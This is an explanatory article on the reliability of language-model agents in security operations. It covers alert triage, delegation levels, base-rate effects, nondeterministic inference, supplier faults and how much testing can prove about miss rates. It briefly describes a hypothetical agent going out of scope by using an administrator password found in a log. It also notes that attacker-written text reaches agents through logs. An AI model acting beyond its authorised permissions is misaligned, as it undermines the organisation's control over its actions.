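# Can language models become reliable enough before they are trusted with cyber operations?

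## What security operations hand to language models, and what stability means there

Cyber operations are the work of protecting computer networks, finding intruders on them and, for armed forces and intelligence services, breaking into the networks of others. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were first used in this work as reading and writing aids. An analyst would paste in an obscure warning and get an explanation in plain English. Many models now run as agents, which plan steps and call software tools to carry them out. An agent can search logs, look up an internet address in a list of known attackers or, with the right permissions, cut a computer off from the network. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) traces the path from text-only helpers through tool-using agents and teams of agents to early systems that run parts of an investigation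 by themselves. An agent that cuts off the wrong computer stops somebody's work, which is more serious than the time a reader loses to a helper's poor explanation.

### One alert, from rule to containment

In most large organisations this work falls to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Suppose that at two in the morning an employee's account signs in from a country where the company has no staff. A log records the sign-in. Software that collects logs from across the company checks the record against a set of detection rules, finds a match and creates an alert.

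The next task is alert triage, in which a first-tier analyst either closes an alert or passes it on for investigation. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, often even though the rule worked correctly. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, use the term "benign triggers" for alerts in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that setting. For example, a sign-in from an unusual location may come from an employee on holiday. To find out, the analyst checks where the account usually signs in, whether the employee's phone confirmed the sign-in and what the account did afterwards.

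If the answers are not reassuring, a more senior analyst takes over and connects the sign-in with other events, such as a new rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address. Once the evidence points to a stolen account, the team takes a containment action to limit the attack, by disabling the account, isolating the laptop or blocking the address.

Security operations center (SOC) teams should examine each alert carefully, but the volume rarely allows it. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke et al., 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. It is therefore often fairer to compare a triage agent with no review at all than with a careful analyst.

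Agents can be used at each of these steps. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes Google agents that write detection rules, triage and investigate alerts, help contain attacks, and search old logs for intrusions the rules missed. In June 2026, only the triage and investigation agent was generally available; Google offered the others as previews. By Google's own figures, the triage and investigation agent has handled more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical manual analysis from 30 minutes to 60 seconds.

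Military cyber commands do the same defensive work on their own networks. Their hunt teams may also look for intruders on an ally's network, where the equipment is unfamiliar and the ally sets the rules. Offensive units break into an adversary's systems to spy on them or disrupt them. A mistake in an offensive operation can spread to a civilian service on the same network, expose the operation or provoke a response, and it can't easily be undone. Results measured on a company's alerts apply to these military missions only to the extent that the conditions match.

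### How much the agent may do

An agent's delegation level is how much it may do before a person has to step in. Four levels cover most arrangements, and the table applies each to the suspicious sign-in.

| Delegation level | What the agent does about the account |
|---|---|
| Advise | It recommends disabling the account; an analyst decides and makes the change |
| Act on approval | It prepares the change and carries it out once an analyst approves |
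| Act unless vetoed | It announces that it will disable the account in five minutes, and does so unless an analyst objects |
| Act alone | It disables the account at once and records what it did |

Other scales define the levels slightly differently. The one in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) runs from recommending, through acting after approval, to acting alone within set bounds, and adds a level at which an agent delegates some of its authority to other agents. The paper also usefully separates autonomy from permission. For example, an agent may be free to act alone on office laptops but have no permission to touch the payroll server at any level of autonomy.

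*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines each level by the user's role. One role is to approve the agent's actions, and the paper lists preventing disengagement and meaningless approvals in that role as an open problem. An analyst who approves the hundredth request of the night without reading it is in effect letting the agent act alone.

Organisations can already buy the higher levels of automation. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends full automation, in which the software acts on whatever it has classed as malicious without waiting for approval. Under semi-automation, some of those actions require approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the release of an agent that autonomously contains attacks detected with high confidence on Microsoft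 365 and Google accounts.

Closing an alert belongs on the same scale, although it looks like paperwork. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms. If it classifies an alert as malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. Analysts can read the agent's reasoning and overturn any verdict, but the workflow brings them only the alerts the agent has classified as malicious. A SOC that would never let an agent disable an account on its own may already let one close alerts on its own many times a day.

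### Stability and its parts

A language model is stable if it behaves the same way when it is run again, when its input changes in ways that should not matter, and when its maker updates the model or service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws most of these properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long measured them separately from average performance.

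Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task take the same steps and reach the same outcome. If an agent receives the sign-in alert ten times, escalates it seven times and closes it three times, whether a real attack is escalated depends on which run handles it. The steps matter even when the outcome is the same. One run may close the alert after finding that the employee is abroad on business, while another may close it without a good reason, after a search that returned nothing. Rabanser and colleagues point out that varying sequences of actions also make an agent harder to audit.

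Robustness is how well performance holds when wording, data format or tools change. For example, a model judging whether an account was stolen should reach the same verdict if a software supplier renames a log field, dates arrive in the American order, or a lookup service times out, because none of these affects what happened to the account.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The agent in Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* attaches a confidence level to each verdict of true or false positive. A SOC could send every verdict below 80% confidence to a person, but if verdicts given at 80% are right only 60% of the time, it will accept more wrong verdicts without review than it expects.

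Staying in scope means acting only on the targets, and with the permissions, that the organisation authorised. An agent can contain an attack and still go out of scope, for instance by using an administrator's password it found in a log.

Rabanser and colleagues score each model as it stands and do not measure whether it stays steady across updates. But a SOC usually rents its model, and the maker can change it, so an agent that passed a test in March may behave differently in June. Their study also leaves out deliberate attacks. A SOC has to consider these because some of the log lines its agent reads contain text that an intruder wrote. Anyone who makes a claim about a SOC agent therefore needs to specify the inputs, tools, users and adversaries for which the claim holds.

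An agent can have all of these properties and still be useless. One that closes every alert, for example, gives the same answer on every run, whatever the wording and after every update. It never touches a system outside its scope, but it misses every attack. Stability is therefore different from reliability, which is the probability that a system does its intended job without unacceptable side effects, over a stated period and under stated conditions.

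Capability is different again, since it concerns what an agent can do on a good run. Rabanser and colleagues treat their dimensions of reliability as independent of capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. The reliability required depends on the delegation level. An agent that picks the right containment action nine times in ten is probably useful as an adviser, because an analyst who checks its suggestions may catch the errors. Acting alone on twenty incidents a week, the same agent would average two wrong actions a week. If its errors are independent, only about 12% of weeks would be free of them (0.9 to the twentieth power).

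Trust is a state of the people who use the agent, and it can drift away from all of this. Mohsin and colleagues make trust an input to autonomy. In their model the autonomy of a SOC system is

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T),$$

where $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ its risk and $T$ the analysts' trust, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two $\lambda$ are weights. Put the most complex and riskiest task into it, with both weights at one half and trust at 0.9, and autonomy comes out at 0.9, which falls in their highest band. At full trust the risk drops out altogether. Trust in turn is a weighted sum of explainability, past performance and low uncertainty, so of two agents with the same record, the one that explains itself better earns more autonomy. The model may well describe how teams behave, but it is a poor rule for how they should.

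### Ten attacks among ten thousand alerts

Error rates that sound small can still produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose that a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and that 10 of them are real attacks. Its agent has a miss rate of 1% (the share of real attacks that it dismisses) and a false alarm rate of 1% (the share of harmless events that it treats as attacks). It flags 9.9 of the 10 attacks on an average day, and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless alerts. That makes about 110 flagged alerts, of which

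$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + 99.9} \approx 9\%$$

are attacks.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the thing one is looking for is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out its consequences for security software. He imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion affects ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion but had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of them to be real, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, though he found no such experiments in computer security.

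Axelsson also saw that a better detection rate hardly raises the share of real attacks among flagged alerts. In the SOC above, cutting the miss rate from 1% to zero raises that share only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To bring it up to half, the false alarm rate has to fall tenfold, to about 0.1%. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because the agent that closes every alert is right 99.9% of the time on this workload, while the agent with two 1% error rates is right only 99% of the time.

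Whether 9% is good or bad depends on whether the agent advises analysts or acts alone. Ramsey and Chakravarty give half an hour for a manual analysis, so analysts would need 55 hours to check the 110 flagged alerts, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000. That is a very good result for an adviser. But if the same agent acted alone and disabled an account for every alert it flagged, it would lock out about 100 innocent users a day.

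### Why the two errors cost different amounts

When a person reviews the model's verdict before acting on it, a false alarm wastes that person's time. Once the agent is allowed to contain attacks itself, a false alarm causes an outage. How serious the outage is depends on the target, since an employee might lose the use of a laptop for an hour, while a hospital might lose access to its patient records.

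When the agent misses an attack, by contrast, nothing happens to reveal the mistake. A closed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues note, and the attack goes on. Mohsin and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach. In the worked example, the agent closes nearly 99,000 alerts every ten days, and one of them is a real attack. A supervisor who rereads a few hundred closed alerts a week will probably go years without finding a missed attack.

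Many intrusions set off more than one alert, which reduces this risk. If an agent misses one alert in a hundred and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all three alerts from an attack is one in a million. If it misreads all three for the same reason, the chance stays near one in a hundred. Consistent errors are therefore worse for the defender here, and a test that reports only the average miss rate won't reveal them, because the average is the same in both cases.

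Rabanser and colleagues keep severe failures out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. The reliability required for a particular action depends on how much harm each possible error would do.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether language models can become reliable enough before organisations trust them with cyber operations combines three questions, and people often mistake evidence on one for an answer to another.

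How reliable an agent must be depends on the action. Knowing the reliability required to sort phishing reports is little help in setting the requirement for isolating a server, and even less for attacking a network.

Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* describes checking the reliability of the company's agent by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on the same alerts. That is the right kind of check, but a buyer needs separate figures for the miss rate and the false-positive rate. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* observed that Google's June 2026 announcement included no false-positive rates and no detailed criteria for when a containment step needs human approval.

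Vendors already sell agents that close phishing reports and contain attacks on user accounts on their own. An organisation that has switched one on can only get proof that it is reliable enough after having decided to trust it.

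## Why the same model gives different answers, and how much of this can be fixed

An agent can escalate a suspicious sign-in on one run and close it on the next, even though the alert and the model are the same. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many systems pick each token partly at random.

### Sampling and temperature

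Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

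*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an invented example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table uses the same scores but replaces the steps with ones that fit the sign-in alert.

| Temperature | Search the sign-in history | Escalate | Ask the employee | Close the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
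| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The sensible first step is the most likely one at every temperature. But at a temperature of 1, in about one of every fifty runs, the agent closes the alert without examining it. In a SOC that handles thousands of alerts a day, that would leave about 20 of every thousand unexamined.

This randomness is repeatable in principle. The software gets its random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Two copies of a model given the same seed and the same input will produce the same text if their arithmetic is exactly the same.

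At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. Test suites and automated graders rely on this setting to give the same output every time, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out, but in practice the output often varies.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers keep only a limited number of digits when they run a model, so they round after each addition, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 23.4 and 23.4. From left to right, it gets 1,253.4, which it rounds to 1,250, then 1,273.4, which it rounds to 1,270. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, then 1,276.8, which it rounds to 1,280. *Notes & Learnings* (2025) runs the same sum in a 16-bit format, which keeps more digits, and still gets 1,276 one way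 and 1,277 the other.

A model does a vast number of such additions for each token. The rounding differences rarely matter, but when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can change which one ranks first.

The order of calculations changes from one run to the next mainly because of batching, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. A model can therefore give a SOC a different answer about the same alert because other users happened to be sending more requests at that moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes the common explanation that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run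 most models, do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. In its test, one large matrix multiplication was repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, and the result was identical to the last bit every time.

To measure the effect, the lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the arithmetic routines to be batch-invariant, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After that, all 1,000 responses were identical.

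*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) eliminated batching by sending every request alone, one after another, and found that answers could still change when the server reused stored work on the opening of a text. A triage agent that begins every request with the same long instructions would trigger this reuse constantly. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism must hold across the whole serving system, because the scheduler and the cache control what the arithmetic routines receive.

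### What the fix costs, and who can use it

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they don't use some of the optimizations that make GPUs fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller Qwen model produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with the normal routines. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the routines into SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, with an average slowdown of 34%. Over 50 trials, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode gave only one output in every test. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

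Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that one request for deterministic output can slow down every request in the batch. Their server handled eleven ordinary requests at a total of 931 tokens a second, but only about 415 when one of them required determinism. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recalculates recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size and goes back if the two results differ. More than half of requests need no correction, and the check adds work only for requests that ask for determinism. *CoRun* (2026) also argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary, and gets determinism by changing how the server schedules its work.

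By 2026, an organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can get the option fairly easily. SGLang has a switch for it. vLLM is another widely used serving program, and its *Batch Invariance* page lists support for several generations of NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. An earlier version of the page listed only NVIDIA's H100 generation and newer.

Customers who rent a model have much less control. Some commercial services accept a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that they may promise only best-effort determinism, because the systems behind them can change. A seed also doesn't prevent the variation caused by batching. With some models, customers can't turn sampling off. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many suppliers' models, tells users that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same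 notice for Claude Sonnet 5.

### From one token to a different verdict

Once two runs differ by a single token, they usually continue to diverge, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests without batching and then repeated them on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

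In a chat, much of this variation is harmless. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true, and 80 different texts about Feynman may contain much the same facts. Counts of distinct outputs therefore overstate how often the substance changes. Variation matters more for an agent, because its software turns some of the text into actions and adds the results to what the model reads next.

Suppose a thief signs in to an employee's account from Lisbon, a city the employee often visits. On one run, the agent searches the last 30 days of sign-ins, finds several from Lisbon and closes the alert. On another, it writes 7 days instead of 30 and finds no earlier sign-ins from Lisbon, so it checks the mail settings, sees a new rule that forwards mail to an outside address, and escalates. The second run reaches the better verdict by luck, because its less thorough search missed the sign-ins that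 made Lisbon look normal.

Two runs can also diverge when the model's output is identical, because the data and services it relies on change. An hour later, the log may hold more records, somebody may have updated the list of known attackers' addresses, or a lookup service may time out. Changing the model's settings cannot remove this variation.

### Changes on the supplier's side

A customer can guard against silent updates by pinning a version, which means requesting the model by a dated name. Anthropic, for example, tells customers who are migrating to replace `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219` with `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. When the supplier retires a pinned version, the customer has to move to a successor and test the agent again, because the successor may accept different settings or have new restrictions. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, adds real-time cyber safeguards, and a security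 team would need to check whether they interfere with its work.

Pinning keeps the model the same, but the systems that serve it can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that, from 5 August 2025, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

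Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other came from a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. The bug could discard the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

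Anthropic's tests missed the damage because they were too noisy and because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept its scores up. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Users' complaints were contradictory because many people were still getting normal answers. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

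Pinning the model version would not have protected a SOC, because the model's name never changed. A supplier's list of changes would not have helped either, because it can't include a fault that nobody has noticed. A team that replayed 100 old alerts a day in early August would have received, on average, less than one affected answer a day, and that answer might still have been correct.

A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. An agent makes many requests in one investigation, so it could have received several bad answers in a row in one case and none in the next. The misrouting rate also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

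Intermediaries can cause changes too. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own setting for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Since then it has passed the setting on to Anthropic. A customer who was already sending the setting could have seen their agent's behaviour change that day, even though the model name and the request stayed the same. OpenRouter announced the change, but a SOC would have had to read its documentation to know.

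### What determinism does for a security team

Deterministic inference is most useful in testing. After a team edits its agent's instructions, it can rerun a set of old alerts and attribute any changed verdict to the edit. If the model varies from run to run, the team has to run each alert many times to tell the effect of the edit from noise. Determinism also helps after an incident, because the team can rerun the case and change one thing at a time to learn why the agent closed an alert about a real attack.

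These reruns require the same search results as well as a deterministic model. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the exact input that the model received, its output, and every tool call and result, so that the team can feed the agent those results again. An exact replay also requires the original run to have been deterministic. If a SOC works in the faster mode and switches to the deterministic one only for the inquiry, the rerun is repeatable but may differ from the run that closed the alert. For an audit, a full log of the original run is therefore more useful than a deterministic rerun. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) asks which parts of a system need to be deterministic, and at what cost, to meet a given governance requirement. In a SOC, the test suite has the strongest case for determinism.

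Determinism helps much less with live triage. It guarantees the same output for the same input, but two alerts are rarely identical, if only because their timestamps differ. It also doesn't make a model robust, so a reworded log line can still change the verdict, and the model will then give the new verdict every time it sees that reworded line.

Setting the temperature to zero can also make a model wrong every time. Suppose that, with sampling, a model escalates a certain kind of attack in 40% of runs, and that its verdict depends on a single token. At temperature zero, it always picks the likelier token and closes all of these alerts. If an attack set off three alerts and the runs were independent, the model would have a 78% chance of escalating at least one with sampling ($1 - 0.6^3$) and no chance at temperature zero. Temperature zero helps with attacks that the model escalates in 60%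 of sampled runs, because the model then escalates them all.

Some researchers would rather keep the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls it "the heartbeat" of artificial cognition in its subtitle. The practical argument for a SOC is that disagreement between runs can be a sign that a verdict is uncertain. If ten runs on one alert split six to four, the alert should probably go to a person, and a single deterministic run would not show that split. But ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and if the model misreads the evidence in the same way each time, all ten will give the same wrong verdict.

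A team that controls the serving software can get varied answers from a model and still reproduce each one. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate seed for each request at temperatures above zero. Ten runs with different seeds can give different answers, and the team can reproduce any run later from its seed and the logged inputs.

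## What testing can prove about a failure rate

A team that can reproduce every run of its agent still has to find out how often the agent is wrong. The usual way is to test it on many cases and count the failures. A short calculation shows how much that count can prove, and the calculation is simplest when there are no failures.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that an agent misses a share $p$ of real attacks. It catches any one attack with probability $1-p$, and if the attacks are independent, it catches $n$ in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent with a miss rate of 1% would get through 100 attacks without a miss 37% of the time, so a clean record on 100 attacks is weak evidence that the rate is any lower. It would get through 299 attacks only 5% of the time. By convention, a team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$ once

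$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{which means} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The 95% describes the test rather than the agent. An agent whose miss rate is exactly $p$ has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck.

If the agent misses one attack, the team has to add the probability of exactly one miss, and the condition becomes

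$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05.$$

That takes nearly 60% more trials. The last column of the table assumes a team that sees 10 confirmed attacks a month.

| Miss rate to support | Attacks needed with no miss | Attacks needed with one miss | Time needed with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 3 months |
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 470 | 30 months |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 25 years |
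| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 250 years |

The team has to choose the number of trials before testing starts. If it plans for 299 attacks but extends the test to 473 after seeing one miss, an agent with a 1% miss rate gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

An agent that meets the limit can still fail the test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, an agent has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attacks without a miss. An agent needs a true miss rate of around 0.1% to have about a three-in-four chance of passing.

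Short clean records prove very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals, and calculates that ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) notes that three successes in three runs are compatible with a success rate as low as 29%. (That figure comes from a two-sided interval; the one-sided rule used here gives 37%.)

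Public safety tests for language models are larger, but they can't support claims of a failure rate much below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of test prompts and found that seven have the 299 prompts needed to support a rate of harmful outputs below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that produces a harmful output once in every thousand prompts would produce none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

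### Only real attacks count

Only real attacks count as trials when measuring a miss rate, so the thousands of harmless alerts that an agent closes correctly add nothing. A team with 10 confirmed attacks a month therefore needs 30 months to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. The SOC in the earlier example, with 10 attacks a day, would need one month to support the same claim, or ten months for a rate below 0.1%.

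The false alarm rate is much easier to measure. That SOC receives 9,990 harmless alerts a day, so it takes about seven hours to collect the 3,000 needed to support a claim that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. Someone still has to confirm that each alert is harmless, which takes 1,500 hours at half an hour per alert.

Few missed attacks are ever confirmed, because most go unnoticed. A team that learns about attacks mainly from its agent's escalations will therefore see a clean record however many the agent misses. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes a similar problem with approvals. If a reviewer rejects the bad proposals and the team counts only the approved runs, a clean record may reflect the reviewer's judgment rather than the agent's, and the reviewer will be gone once the agent acts alone. To measure a miss rate, a team has to find attacks without relying on the agent,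 for example through outside reports or by staging attacks itself.

The leading language model can also change many times during a 30-month trial. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one index of capability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports that the leader of this index had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A team that started its 30-month trial in February 2024 would have finished in August 2026, after all 17 changes.

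In seven weeks, the same team would see about 16 attacks. If its agent caught them all, the team could claim a miss rate below 17%.

A SOC doesn't have to switch every time a better model comes out, and many won't. But a team that waits for proof of a model's reliability will be using one that its competitors, and probably its attackers, replaced long ago.

### Where the assumptions fail

The zero-failure rule assumes independent trials, but attacks often come in campaigns. Thirty phishing emails written with the same kit are closer to one trial than to thirty, because an agent that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

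Repeated runs of the same case aren't fully independent either. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a low-cost model working on airline customer-service tasks succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts, and in all five attempts on 8.0% of tasks. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded all five times on only about 0.2% of tasks, so success evidently depended a good deal on the task. If a team runs 30 attacks ten times each, its 300 runs count as between 30 and 300 independent trials. On a server with fully deterministic inference, all ten runs of each attack are identical, so the team has exactly 30 independent trials, which supports a miss rate below about 10%.

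The assumption a SOC is least able to guarantee is that the agent's version stays fixed. Its own staff edit the agent's instructions and connect new tools, and the 2025 fault at Anthropic changed some answers while the model's name stayed the same. Suppose an agent catches 150 attacks, its maker replaces the model, and the new version catches 150 more. Only the last 150 of those 300 trials tested the agent now in use, and they support a miss rate below 2%.

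The test cases also have to match operating conditions, including how often each kind of attack occurs. For example, an agent might miss 0.2% of familiar attacks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the attacks in its test are unfamiliar, its overall miss rate is 0.4%. If 10% of the attacks on the live network are unfamiliar, it misses 2.2%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that the reliability of ordinary software varies from one user to another for this reason, and that a test in one environment can't predict it in a different one. Attackers can also choose the inputs an agent handles worst, and a random sample of past attacks doesn't account for that.

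### The limits found in aviation and nuclear power

Engineers ran into these limits when they began using software to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

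Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failure. If the observer starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time $t$ after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. Likewise, if an observer starts out thinking every miss rate is equally likely and then sees an agent catch 300 attacks in a row, the observer should put the chance that it catches all of the next 300 at about one half.

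Triage agents don't need to be as reliable as flight controls, and ordinary statistical tests can establish a miss rate of 1% or 0.1% if there are enough attacks to test on. The aviation results apply more directly to actions with catastrophic consequences, such as shutting down control systems at a power station. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that did not let designers assume safety-critical software had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it had to act. Plants that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate protection systems.

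Having two agents check every alert doesn't get a SOC around the limit, because both may miss the same attacks. If each misses 1% of attacks and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.01%. Butler and Finelli, who examined this assumption for programs written by separate teams, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. To prove that a pair of agents misses fewer than 0.01% of attacks, a team would have to test the pair itself on 30,000 attacks.

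In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can still quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also argued that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

### Staged and replayed attacks

When there are too few attacks to test a system, testers can create more. Butler and Finelli showed that faster testing helps most with systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives ten inputs a second and the test runs at the same speed, proving that it meets their one-in-a-billion requirement takes over a million years. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the proof takes 16 days. They warned that systems that receive inputs rarely usually need more time to process each one, and that the tester also has to judge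 whether every answer is correct.

By this standard, a triage agent that sees 10 attacks a month is a very slow system. A team that stages the attacks itself could run 3,000 in 50 hours, at the 60 seconds per alert that Google reports for its agent, and would know the right answers in advance. The hard part is finding 3,000 attacks that differ from each other and resemble what the SOC will face.

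Replayed data contain real attacks among real background activity. But a team can only replay attacks that somebody noticed, so its collection leaves out the kind that goes undetected. A language model's training data may also include published accounts of well-known intrusions, in which case the model could recognise an attack without investigating it.

Synthetic attacks can fill some of these gaps. A team can write attacks that it has never seen, vary them one detail at a time, and hide them in the live stream to test the whole workflow, including the analysts. But a thousand attacks produced by one script may share the same telltale signs, and the agent's results on them are far from independent. The mix of attacks is also the team's guess about what attackers will do.

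Harder tests are better for finding faults than for estimating failure rates. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes accelerated tests that run an agent through more tasks, feed it corrupted or hostile data, or make its tools fail. An agent that misses 8% of attacks under such stress may miss 2% or 0.2% in normal use, and the test alone can't show which. Engineers can often use a metal part's wear under a heavy load to calculate its wear under a normal one. Littlewood and Strigini found no comparable measure of stress for software, and saw stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs.

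Testers can also extrapolate from the queries they have run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then uses the statistics of extreme values to forecast the risk over a much larger number of queries. A team could learn more from this than from a count of zero failures, but the forecast assumes that future queries will be like past ones, and a new kind of attack would break that assumption.

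### Prior evidence, repairs and new versions

A team usually knows something about an agent before testing it. It may know how the agent did in another SOC, or how earlier versions performed, and Bayesian statistics lets it combine that knowledge with its own test results. Suppose the team thinks the agent is equally likely to miss 0.1% of attacks or 5%. If the agent then catches 60 attacks in a row, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that it misses only 0.1% from 50% to 95%. At 10 attacks a month, this test takes six months instead of 30.

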